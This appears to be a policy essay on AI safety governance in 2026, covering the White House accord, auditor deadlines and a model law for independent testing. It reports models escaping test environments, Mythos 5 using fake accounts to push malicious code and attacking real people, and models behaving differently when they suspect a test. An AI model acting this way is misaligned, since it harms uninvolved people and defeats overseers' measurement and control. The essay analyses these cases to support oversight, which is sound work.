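On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The accord is an agreement, not a law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the controls work. A committee of independent board members should then receive reports from all of them.

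Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It did not contain any dates either. The companies agreed those on 3 December with a government task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

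| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated roadmap for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI, which signed in September. The companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish their work. The deadline for the controls to operate will depend on the roadmap each company writes.

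### Auditors before standards

An auditor normally compares what a company does with a written standard, but under this timetable the auditor may arrive a month before the standard exists. Suppose a company has a barrier meant to keep models off the internet during tests. Anthropic has already reported four cases in which its models got out of a test environment and into other people's systems. An auditor hired in December can try to get a model past the barrier and count the escapes. But without a standard, the auditor cannot say whether one escape in a thousand attempts is acceptable.

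Each company will eventually be audited against its own standard. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards". Under the accord, auditors are to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A weak control could therefore pass if it works as the company intended.

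It may be worth hiring the auditors first, as Kenneth Lindsay wanted to do with the staff for the county colleges. An auditor already in place in January can warn a company that a draft standard is too vague to test. But auditors who help to write a standard will later be judging their own work.

A one-month gap will probably do little harm, because a serious audit is likely to take longer than that. The lack of a common standard matters more. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but have not said when they will finish. Until they do, there could be six different standards, and a good report on one company will be hard to compare with one on another. The EU asked for common standards first and is still waiting for most of them. The companies can move faster under the White House timetable because they do not have to agree on anything before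 hiring their auditors.

Finding auditors whom everyone trusts may be harder. The companies gave themselves four weeks from the December meeting, so they will have to choose among people who already do this work. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some of these evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI catastrophes. The Commerce Department's centre for AI standards could be an alternative, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, and this arrangement has raised doubts about the centre's independence too.

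### What companies do while they wait

The next dates in all three places fall between 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, but missing them would have very different consequences.

| | Colorado | South Korea | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier | None; the legislature set the date | None for the duties; the ministry controls the grace period | Each company, with an auditor it chooses |
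| Default | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 | Duties continue; unclear whether fines start automatically | No legal consequence |
| Penalty | Up to $20,000 per violation | Up to 30 million won, suspended for now | None |
| Firms meanwhile | Prepare for the new law, or bet on another delay | Must comply, but risk little if they do not | Hire auditors and write their own standards |

A company in Colorado that waited until 2026 broke no law and saved the cost of assessments that the state no longer requires. A company that waits in South Korea breaks the law, though it faces no fines for now. That difference should matter most to companies that care about their legal record, and least to small ones that doubt the ministry will notice them.

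The American companies have promised to act before any law makes them. This costs them money that Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, do not have to spend. The task force has told AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the accord provides no sanction. Its dates have no more legal force than the date Edward Boyle announced in 1964 for raising the school leaving age. Councils took that date seriously, but a later government moved it.

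The dates make some failures easy to see. On 1 January anyone can ask the six companies whether they have hired an auditor, and the answer will be yes or no. It is much harder to judge whether a company's standards are any good, and under the accord the auditor reports on the controls to the company's own board.

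## AI duties that wait for evidence

R. A. Butler could count the school places and teachers he lacked in 1944, and anyone who doubted his figures could check them. People who call an AI duty impracticable today may mean that nobody has agreed what compliance looks like, that too few people are qualified to check it, or that nobody knows how to measure what the law is trying to control. A committee can settle a definition and a government can pay to train inspectors, but no government can guarantee that scientists will discover how to measure something by a particular date.

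### Definitions, assessors and measurements

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a duty that lacks only an agreed standard. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In one example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on capability research, 19 per cent on serving customers and 4 per cent on other research. A company can measure its chip use, but someone has to define the categories. If engineers train a model to make fewer mistakes in medical advice, one company could record the work as safety research and another as capability research. A regulator could prevent this inconsistency by publishing definitions with worked examples, though agreeing on them can take years, as the EU's late standards show.

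A shortage of assessors would delay a different proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) wants the law to put outside evaluators inside every company that builds frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the testing organisation Apollo Research, explains why visiting evaluators are not enough. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, but a recent incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's own monitoring and procedures, which an outsider with only a copy of the model cannot see.

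Apollo was still preparing for this role in September 2026. Governments could close the gap as Butler's ministry did with teachers, by paying for training and licensing the people who complete it. They could also count the posts filled at each company. Percy Harris's 1944 argument also applies, since people are more likely to train for a job that the law is certain to create.

Another of Amodei's proposals would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". More assessors would not be enough to carry this out, because they would need a way to measure how safe a model is. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover writes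 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down a great deal. To make a compelling safety case, researchers need tests whose results predict what a model will do in ordinary use.

### When a model suspects a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on the open road. AI models can also recognise tests, even when nobody has programmed them to cheat. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this ability "evaluation awareness". A regulator would want what the paper calls "evaluation invariance", which means that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it.

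The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives the figure.

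A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, and a law that relies on test results needs to know how often it does act. Suppose a company may release a model only if the model does something harmful in no more than one test in a thousand. Let *a* be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, and *h* the rate at which it does harm when it suspects nothing. In the worst case, suspicion stops the harm completely, and then

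measured rate = (1 − a) × h

With *a* at 96 per cent and *h* at 1 per cent, the model would suspect nothing in 400 of ten thousand tests and do harm in about four of those. Its measured rate of harm would be 0.04 per cent, so it would pass easily, although its rate when unsuspecting was ten times the legal limit. If suspicion made no difference to its behaviour, the same model would do harm in about a hundred tests and fail. A regulator who knows only that *a* is 96 per cent cannot tell which case applies.

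Anthropic has tried to measure the link between test awareness and behaviour. In 43 per cent of transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's internals showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results.

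A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, was taking one of AISI's hacking tests when it tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI then reran the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

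A test can make a model look more or less harmful than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence, even if the model thought nothing was real. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulations can hurt them. Good behaviour deserves less weight, since it may stop once the model no longer suspects a test.

XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. If a law required proof of improvement, the certifier would have to settle that dispute. In Britain a court might also ask, as the Law Lords did in the Tameside case, whether the certifier had taken reasonable steps to find the relevant facts. A clean test score would be a weak answer, because developers themselves warn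 about relying on such scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, might be able to detect whether the model is behaving well only because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* singles out Anthropic's earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as influential. In that work, researchers weakened the internal signals associated with being tested, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This is a way to estimate *h* in the formula, so it could help close the measurement gap.

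Interpretability tools cannot yet support a law on their own. To arrive at the 43 per cent figure, as cheema explains, an investigator reviewed each transcript with these tools, and an AI model acting as judge scored it from 1 to 10, with scores of 6 or more counted. The figure therefore depends on how well the tools read the model and how the judge scored what they found.

If a law let developers release a model whenever inspectors found nothing wrong inside it, any fault that the inspectors' interpretability tools missed would reach the public. The tools could still give inspectors a reason to look harder at a model that had passed its other tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a team's turn to testable tasks based on safety problems in today's models. Work like this may produce better tools, but lawmakers cannot assume when it will.

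Watching models after release may not make up for weak tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model's bad actions were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. The Crowther Report warned in 1959 that schools might be ready for a higher leaving age for only a few years. Legislators who wait for better evidence on AI may likewise find that it has become harder to get.

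### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* describes this problem as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may impose rules that do not work or were never needed, but if they wait for strong evidence, harm may occur before protections are in place. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which has the backing of many governments, and its latest edition appeared in February 2026.

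*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) argues from a developer's perspective that it was difficult to design the right policies before AI had its larger effects, even where the will existed, because nobody knew what form those effects would take. Anthropic and others therefore argued for measures that would help governments react later, such as transparency laws and better data on jobs. Amodei thought these measures were insufficient but the most that had seemed possible.

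In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues want AI policy to be guided by evidence and to produce more of it. They recommend encouraging companies to test models before release, protecting outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and monitoring harm after release. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are more suspicious of calls for evidence, which they compare to tobacco and fossil fuel companies' use of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They also think a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks, and they list fifteen regulatory goals that would help governments learn about the dangers.

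The tobacco comparison fits some of the evidence better than the rest. Cigarette companies had research that the public had not seen, and AI companies likewise know about their own incidents and internal tests. A law could make them share this information. But no company has a reliable test of whether an advanced model is safe, so a law could not make them share one.

Both groups of researchers would start by requiring companies to produce information. We can therefore fairly tell a request for evidence from an excuse for delay by checking whether the person making it supports rules that would supply the evidence. David Eccles partly failed this test when he asked for confident teachers but set no date for the extra year that would have given them experience. A duty to report serious incidents can begin without waiting for more evidence, because a company can report that its model broke into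 somebody's computer before anyone agrees on how to measure the model's danger.

### If-then commitments

The higher school leaving age in the 1944 Act had to wait until the country had the means to provide it. AI companies have instead tried a condition based on danger, requiring a safeguard once a model gains a capability that calls for it. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain thing, and to delay deployment or even development if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company would ensure that users could not easily get this help from it.

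A duty that begins only when tests find a dangerous capability spares companies the cost of guarding against dangers that never appear. But it allows no lead time after the capability is found, so a company has to anticipate it and prepare in advance. If the tests miss the capability, the safeguard is never required.

Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023, promising to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks, and sixteen companies made related promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These policies had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with dangerous weapons. Anthropic thus let doubt trigger the safeguard, whereas under section 35 of the 1944 Act a minister's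 doubt kept the school leaving age from rising.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since loosened their promises to pause. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued. It also acknowledged that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

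The first reason is about competition, and better tests would not remove it. The second is the measurement gap. Anthropic was also both the company under the duty and the certifier, and it could rewrite the condition. Its August 2026 risk report records new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders cannot rely on a threshold that the company can change by itself, even though there can be good reasons to change one.

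Anthropic later postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and described Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments. The company chose to delay nine months after it had given up its promise to pause under set conditions.

### A law that makes development wait

Amodei's outline of 30 November 2026 would put similar limits into law, so that a careful company's American rivals would have to follow them too. Parekh explains that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could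 block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

The outline also includes a waiting period aimed at the use of AI to build ever better AI with little human involvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

The 1944 Act delayed the duty and let everyone carry on as before, whereas a waiting period for more capable AI models would bind at once and delay development. It would be much easier to apply than the thresholds because nobody would have to prove that a model was dangerous. But unless the agency acted, the wait would end on schedule even if the evaluators had learned nothing. Somebody would also have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable, and a company might try to avoid the wait by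 improving its models in many small steps.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supports the idea but considers the period too short. In the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress. In the model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of training causes a delay of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

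Westover objects more strongly to any plan that relies on companies proving their models safe. There would be heavy pressure to approve models, and auditors without a sound method could approve dangerous ones. Even perfect tests of each release would miss other dangers, such as the theft of a company's methods. Westover would slow development without waiting for a science of risk assessment, and suggests keeping models out of AI research for their first six months or limiting the computing power spent on that research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap on computing for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by about a year. Like Lifland, they come from the AI Futures Project, so their estimate is not an independent check on Lifland's figures, but it suggests that a rule based on something countable could achieve more than a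 short wait.

Lifland accepts that the government should be able to block models, even though its decisions would be contested, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own risks. That is a good reason to give a regulator the power, but it does not address Westover's worry that the regulator will rarely use it. A rule with a fixed period or a numerical cap would depend less on the regulator's willingness to act.

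Amodei and Lifland also disagree about China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland wants to pause research as soon as possible and then negotiate. A domestic waiting period cannot settle this disagreement, but companies and officials would learn how to run such a period.

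Twelve days before Amodei's outline appeared, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing AI would mean in practice. The outline partly answers that complaint, since a ban of 60 to 90 days is specific enough to draft, but its thresholds are still too vague. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which acknowledged that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow development deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to create them.

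Congress may take up some of these ideas in 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the prospects for legislation to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though the White House may resist. Until a law passes, Anthropic can end its 14-day experiment at any time.

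## Designing a conditional start date for an AI duty

A law that made AI companies submit new models to outside testers could not take full effect on the day it passed, because there are too few testers. Its drafters could borrow deferred commencement from the Education Act 1944, but they would first need to know how the two cases differ.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In 1944 the state had to supply the missing classrooms and teachers, and the children who would have to stay at school could neither provide them nor stop others from providing them. AI companies have much more influence over whether a testing duty can begin, because evaluators need models, training records and internal documents that only the companies hold. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user and depend on the companies'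 goodwill for anything further.

A company that wanted to avoid the duty could be slow to grant access, hire away the best evaluators, and then argue that the country had too few evaluators for the duty to begin. Not every company would do this, since some customers and insurers may prefer audited models, and Anthropic has asked for compulsory evaluation. But the law has to work for the least willing company too. The closest parallel in 1944 is the employers, who stood to lose young workers to the county colleges and whose staff the ministry hoped would teach there.

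The AI duty is easier to staff. The ministry wanted 13,000 extra teachers before it raised the school leaving age to fifteen. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five, so a few dozen evaluators might be enough to test all their models.

AI also changes much faster than schools did. A classroom that held thirty pupils in 1947 still held about thirty in 1972. Amodei points out that within four years AI models went from barely being able to program to writing most of the leading AI companies' code. A duty drafted in 2022 to check what chatbots write could have missed the danger of a model using fake accounts to pressure a developer, as Mythos 5 did in July 2026. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep altering their systems.

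Tom Woodin, Gary McCulloch and Steven Cowan, historians of the school leaving age, point out that Britain was a colonial manufacturing power when the age rose to fourteen, and that its post-war growth was ending when the age rose to sixteen. They urge caution about connecting reforms across such "wildly different historical spheres", according to Bloom (2012), in *An age-old dilemma of when to let them go*. Comparing these reforms with AI regulation requires even more caution, because they differ more from it than from each other.

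However, the same historians thought officials could learn from the past. They wrote a briefing note for the civil servants preparing to make education or training compulsory until eighteen, and expected their work to be most useful on how to prepare for such a change (*Raising the school leaving age*, a summary from UKRI, the public research funder). A drafter can use the history of schools to see which gaps in a law let people put off a duty, and try to close them, although nobody can work out from that history how long it takes to train an AI evaluator.

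### A clause for independent testing

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, released alongside Amodei's essay in June 2026, would require frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Governments and industry would meanwhile set standards for these evaluators and ensure they had funding and access. A legislature could write the start date for such a duty as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

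1. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must have an accredited evaluator test it, and must publish a summary of the results. A frontier model is one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.
2. This duty begins six months after the Audit Office certifies that there are enough evaluators. There are enough when at least four accredited teams are at work and the teams have passed a trial on twelve models.
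3. The Audit Office must publish its figures every quarter, and must issue the certificate as soon as they meet the condition.
4. The minister must pay for training, accreditation and the trial out of a levy on developers.
5. From the day this law passes, developers must publish their safety policies, report serious incidents, keep their test records, and give evaluators the access they need for training and the trial.
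6. If the duty has not begun within two years, it begins then.
7. The legislature may vote to postpone that date by six months, and may do so twice. Before each vote, the minister must publish evidence that there are still too few evaluators and a plan for the extra time.
8. If the duty begins without a certificate, a developer may use a simpler independent review until six months after the Audit Office issues one. A developer that has refused evaluators access may not do so, and must hold back its new models until an accredited team has tested them.

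The clause requires a test but sets no pass mark, because nobody can yet reliably measure whether an advanced model is safe. Evaluators can still report what they find. The main obstacle to this duty is a shortage of people, which a government can address.

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier model in a way that changes as the technology advances. Anthropic's framework would instead cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, at companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Companies can check for themselves whether they meet those thresholds, but after several years the thresholds may cover too many models or too few. Under the changing definition, a regulator would have to publish a list of covered models for companies to consult.

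### A condition that someone can count

Section 35 of the 1944 Act gave no figures for what was practicable. The clause for the AI duty uses two measures that Brundage and colleagues suggest for AI auditing: the total capacity of auditors and how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

Suppose five developers each release four frontier models a year, and testing each model takes one team two months. The twenty tests would take forty team-months, and three teams can supply only thirty-six in a year. A fourth team would raise the supply to forty-eight, leaving eight team-months for a second team to repeat four of the tests and check the quality of the originals.

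Before the duty begins, the teams have no compulsory tests, so they can spend their time on the trial. Two teams independently examine each of the twelve models, and they must agree on at least ten. Teams that would agree nine times in ten over the long run have an 89 per cent chance of reaching ten, while those that would agree only six times in ten have an 8 per cent chance.

Agreement is not enough, because two careless teams that approved everything would agree every time. Specialists should therefore plant faults in six of the models, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage code, and the teams should have to find at least five. Each trial would need new faults, or evaluators would learn to find the old ones and little else. Even then, natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones, and a model may hide its faults if it detects that it is being tested. The certificate should therefore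 state only what a successful trial would show, that the evaluators were competent by current standards.

### Who certifies and who pays

The Audit Office in the clause is a public auditor that reports to the legislature, like Britain's National Audit Office. It has no reason to delay the duty, unlike a minister who wants to save money or a company that wants to avoid tests. It may know little about AI, but it only has to count teams and check the trial results. Once the figures meet the condition, it has no discretion to wait.

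The body that certifies that there are enough evaluators should also be separate from the body that accredits them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for accreditation, modelled on the board that the United States set up after the Enron scandal to oversee company auditors. Such a body would help to create the supply of evaluators, so it would be judging its own work if it also certified that the supply was sufficient. The European Commission would have had the same conflict under the trigger that EU legislators rejected.

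The rules for accreditation also need to define independence. A firm that helped design a company's safety controls, for example, should not test them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord calls for independent assessments but does not set out who may conduct them or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. The criticism is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and could gain from stricter rules.

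Payment can also compromise independence. Failures such as Enron showed the danger of company auditors earning most of their income from a few large clients. Every AI evaluator would face the same danger, because there are only about five frontier developers. Under the levy, the accrediting body could collect the money from all the developers and assign an evaluator to each model, so no developer could reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

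Khan suggests that with so few developers, a government-run service might be faster and more independent than a new private profession. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, because governments struggle to recruit and keep the experts they need. The clause could leave this open by allowing a government institute to be one of the four teams, as long as it passed the same trial and the minister could not influence its findings.

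The levy would also protect the preparations from other demands on public money. McCulloch writes in The Conversation that the Treasury warned throughout the 1960s of dire economic consequences if the leaving age rose to sixteen. A minister with a dedicated levy would not have to win that argument every year. Some of the money could train university researchers, who already have many of the necessary technical skills and could work on audits part-time. If the minister spent too little, legislators would see it in the quarterly figures long before the backstop date.

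### Duties that can begin at once

Companies can publish their safety policies without waiting for accredited evaluators, and California already requires publication under SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Khan thinks Congress could set up transparency requirements faster than any other part of a federal law, because it could copy the forms that companies already fill in.

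The federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 would replace state laws on frontier safety. Khan also warns that if Congress cancelled those laws before the federal tests existed, the public could go years without either. A country that adopted the model clause should therefore keep its existing AI laws in force at least until the full duty began.

The most important interim duty is to give evaluators access, because without it they could not practise on a company's models, and the company could much more easily prevent the condition from being met. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their secrets, but they already show confidential papers to financial auditors and potential buyers. They could let a few members of each evaluation team read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

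Evaluators may also need legal protection. A small firm might refuse to assess the riskiest models for fear that a much richer company would sue it over an unfavourable report. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. Without this, the country could have enough evaluators but none willing to assess the riskiest models.

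### The backstop and its extensions

A longer deadline does not always produce more preparation. Ministers announced in 1964 that the leaving age would rise to sixteen, but according to UKRI, local authorities moved slowly until the years just before 1972. A long wait also means that an AI duty may no longer fit the technology when it starts. Two years should be enough to train several small teams, but nobody can be sure, so the clause allows up to another year.

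The procedure for extensions resembles Thelma Cazalet Keir's defeated amendment of 1944, which Arthur Greenwood supported because the minister would have to come to the House each year and "face the music" (Hansard). The clause allows extensions of six months at a time instead of a year because AI changes so quickly, and the duty begins if the legislature does not vote for one. The only permitted ground is a shortage of evaluators, so a government could not use an extension to save money, as ministers did when in 1968 they postponed raising the school leaving age to sixteen.

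Shorter extensions mean more debates, and legislators may come to approve extensions without much thought. The published plan should make this harder at the second extension, when legislators can compare what the minister promised with what happened.

### How often the backstop would decide the start

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each quarter that the evaluators meet the condition and the Audit Office certifies it. With six months' lead time and a two-year backstop, the certificate has to come within eighteen months to decide the start date. That gives the evaluators six chances, and the probability that they miss all of them is

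0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

The backstop would therefore decide the start in about 53 per cent of cases. If ministers and companies responded to the deadline by doubling the quarterly chance to 20 per cent, the figure would fall to 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. But companies that preferred to delay might halve the chance instead.

| | 5% a quarter | 10% a quarter | 20% a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backstop decides the start | 74% | 53% | 26% |
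| No certificate by the backstop date | 66% | 43% | 17% |
| Average time until the duty begins | 22 months | 20 months | 17 months |

The first two rows differ because a certificate may arrive in the last six months before the backstop date. The full duty then begins on that date and there are enough evaluators, but companies get less than six months' notice.

Doubling the chance from 10 to 20 per cent brings the start forward by only three months on average. The greater benefit is that, with the two-year backstop unchanged, it sharply reduces the risk of the duty beginning without enough evaluators, to 17 per cent. Keeping the chance at 10 per cent and moving the backstop to four years would reduce that risk slightly less, to 19 per cent.

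Extensions help less than one might expect. If the chance of the certificate being issued is 10 per cent each quarter, a six-month extension has only a 19 per cent chance of producing it. After both extensions, the condition would still be unmet in 28 per cent of cases. With no backstop, the duty would take an average of three years to begin, and in 12 per cent of cases there would still be no certificate after five years.

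These results depend on assumed numbers, and the real chance would change over time. It would probably be low at first, while people trained, and then rise. But if six quarters passed without a certificate, legislators should suspect that the chance had been lower than 10 per cent all along. A minister who asked for an extension would need to explain why the next two quarters would go better than the last eight.

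It is also uncertain how much a deadline would speed up the work. Ellen Wilkinson credited the date with getting schools ready in 1947, but the date in the 1936 Act had no such effect in its first year. So a drafter has to plan for the backstop date arriving before the evaluators are ready.

### Three rules for an unmet condition

The simplest rule is to start the duty on the backstop date even if there are too few accredited testers. Suppose the country has only one accredited team by then, which can carry out six proper tests a year when developers need twenty. If the team tested every model, it could spend less than a third of the proper time on each. Otherwise, most developers would have to wait or break the law, and the largest might book the team first. Schools managed in 1947 partly because average classes in secondary moderns grew by only about two pupils, whereas this team would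 have more than three times the work it could handle.

Another rule is to apply a simpler duty until the condition is met. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can give. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, reviewers rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, they see more confidential material, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Under the model clause, the simpler duty could require the lowest level and the full duty the second. The evaluation group METR has already carried out one of the first reviews of this kind, examining Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

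Developers may like the simpler review and do nothing to end it. The clause is meant to prevent this by withdrawing the option from any developer that refuses access. But a developer could cooperate just enough to keep the option while hoping the trial fails, and the Audit Office would find that hard to prove.

The strictest rule is to delay the activity itself, so that nobody may release a new frontier model until an accredited team has tested it. The United States began requiring medicines to be approved before sale after a drug called sulfanilamide killed over a hundred people in 1937. Under this rule, AI companies would have a strong reason to help train evaluators, but also a reason to press for lower accreditation standards.

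At 10 per cent a quarter, the average wait for a certificate after the backstop date would be two and a half years. Few legislatures would stop all new releases for that long over a shortage of a few teams. If companies expected legislators to give way, they would have less reason to prepare. A ban on release would also leave companies free to use untested models internally, where some of the risks arise.

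| Rule | Companies' reason to help | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Start anyway | Moderate: they need evaluators to comply | Rushed tests, or duties that many cannot meet |
| Simpler duty | Weak, unless obstruction has a cost | The temporary review becomes permanent |
| Hold back the activity | Strong, if they believe the law will hold | Long stoppages and pressure for easy approval |

OpenAI's framework addresses a related problem by letting a developer release a model if the government evaluator does not finish testing it in time. Khan objects that the requirement would bind only as far as the agency had the staff to keep up. The exception would also give companies a reason to want a slow evaluator. Under the simpler duty, an outsider would at least have reviewed the model before its release.

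The simpler duty seems best for general testing, with a ban on release reserved for companies that obstruct the preparations. A ban would be easier to justify for a narrower and more dangerous activity, such as releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The harm from an untested release could then be far greater than the harm from delay, and the ban would affect fewer products.

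### Would a backstop produce empty compliance?

Critics of deadlines can cite the raising of the school leaving age to sixteen, after which pupils had to stay until the end of the summer term, well after their exams. Bloom reports that in some schools more than half of the final-year pupils stayed away. This may have been a local or seasonal problem, since Nicola Sheldon found no general jump in truancy, but those pupils were complying with the law only on paper. The duty to stay in education or training until eighteen also took effect on schedule, yet participation soon fell back, according to the University of Bath.

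Sir Geoffrey Shakespeare, a Liberal National MP, feared in 1944 that a premature date would do lasting damage. He told the Commons that if the leaving age rose to sixteen before the schools were ready, there would be "a popular reaction" against keeping children at school (Hansard).

A worthless test of an AI model could be worse than no test, because it might lead people to trust the model more than they should. Brundage and colleagues warn that "asking the impossible" of auditors encourages corner-cutting. Desai adds that customers may mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

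This is a good argument against starting the full duty regardless, but a weaker one against having a backstop, because the simpler review requires only work that evaluators can already do. Each published summary should state its level of assurance and what the reviewers did not examine, so that readers do not mistake it for a full test. Some companies will still treat the review as a formality, but without a backstop they might face no outside review at all, and evaluators would have less chance to learn which parts of the review were useless.

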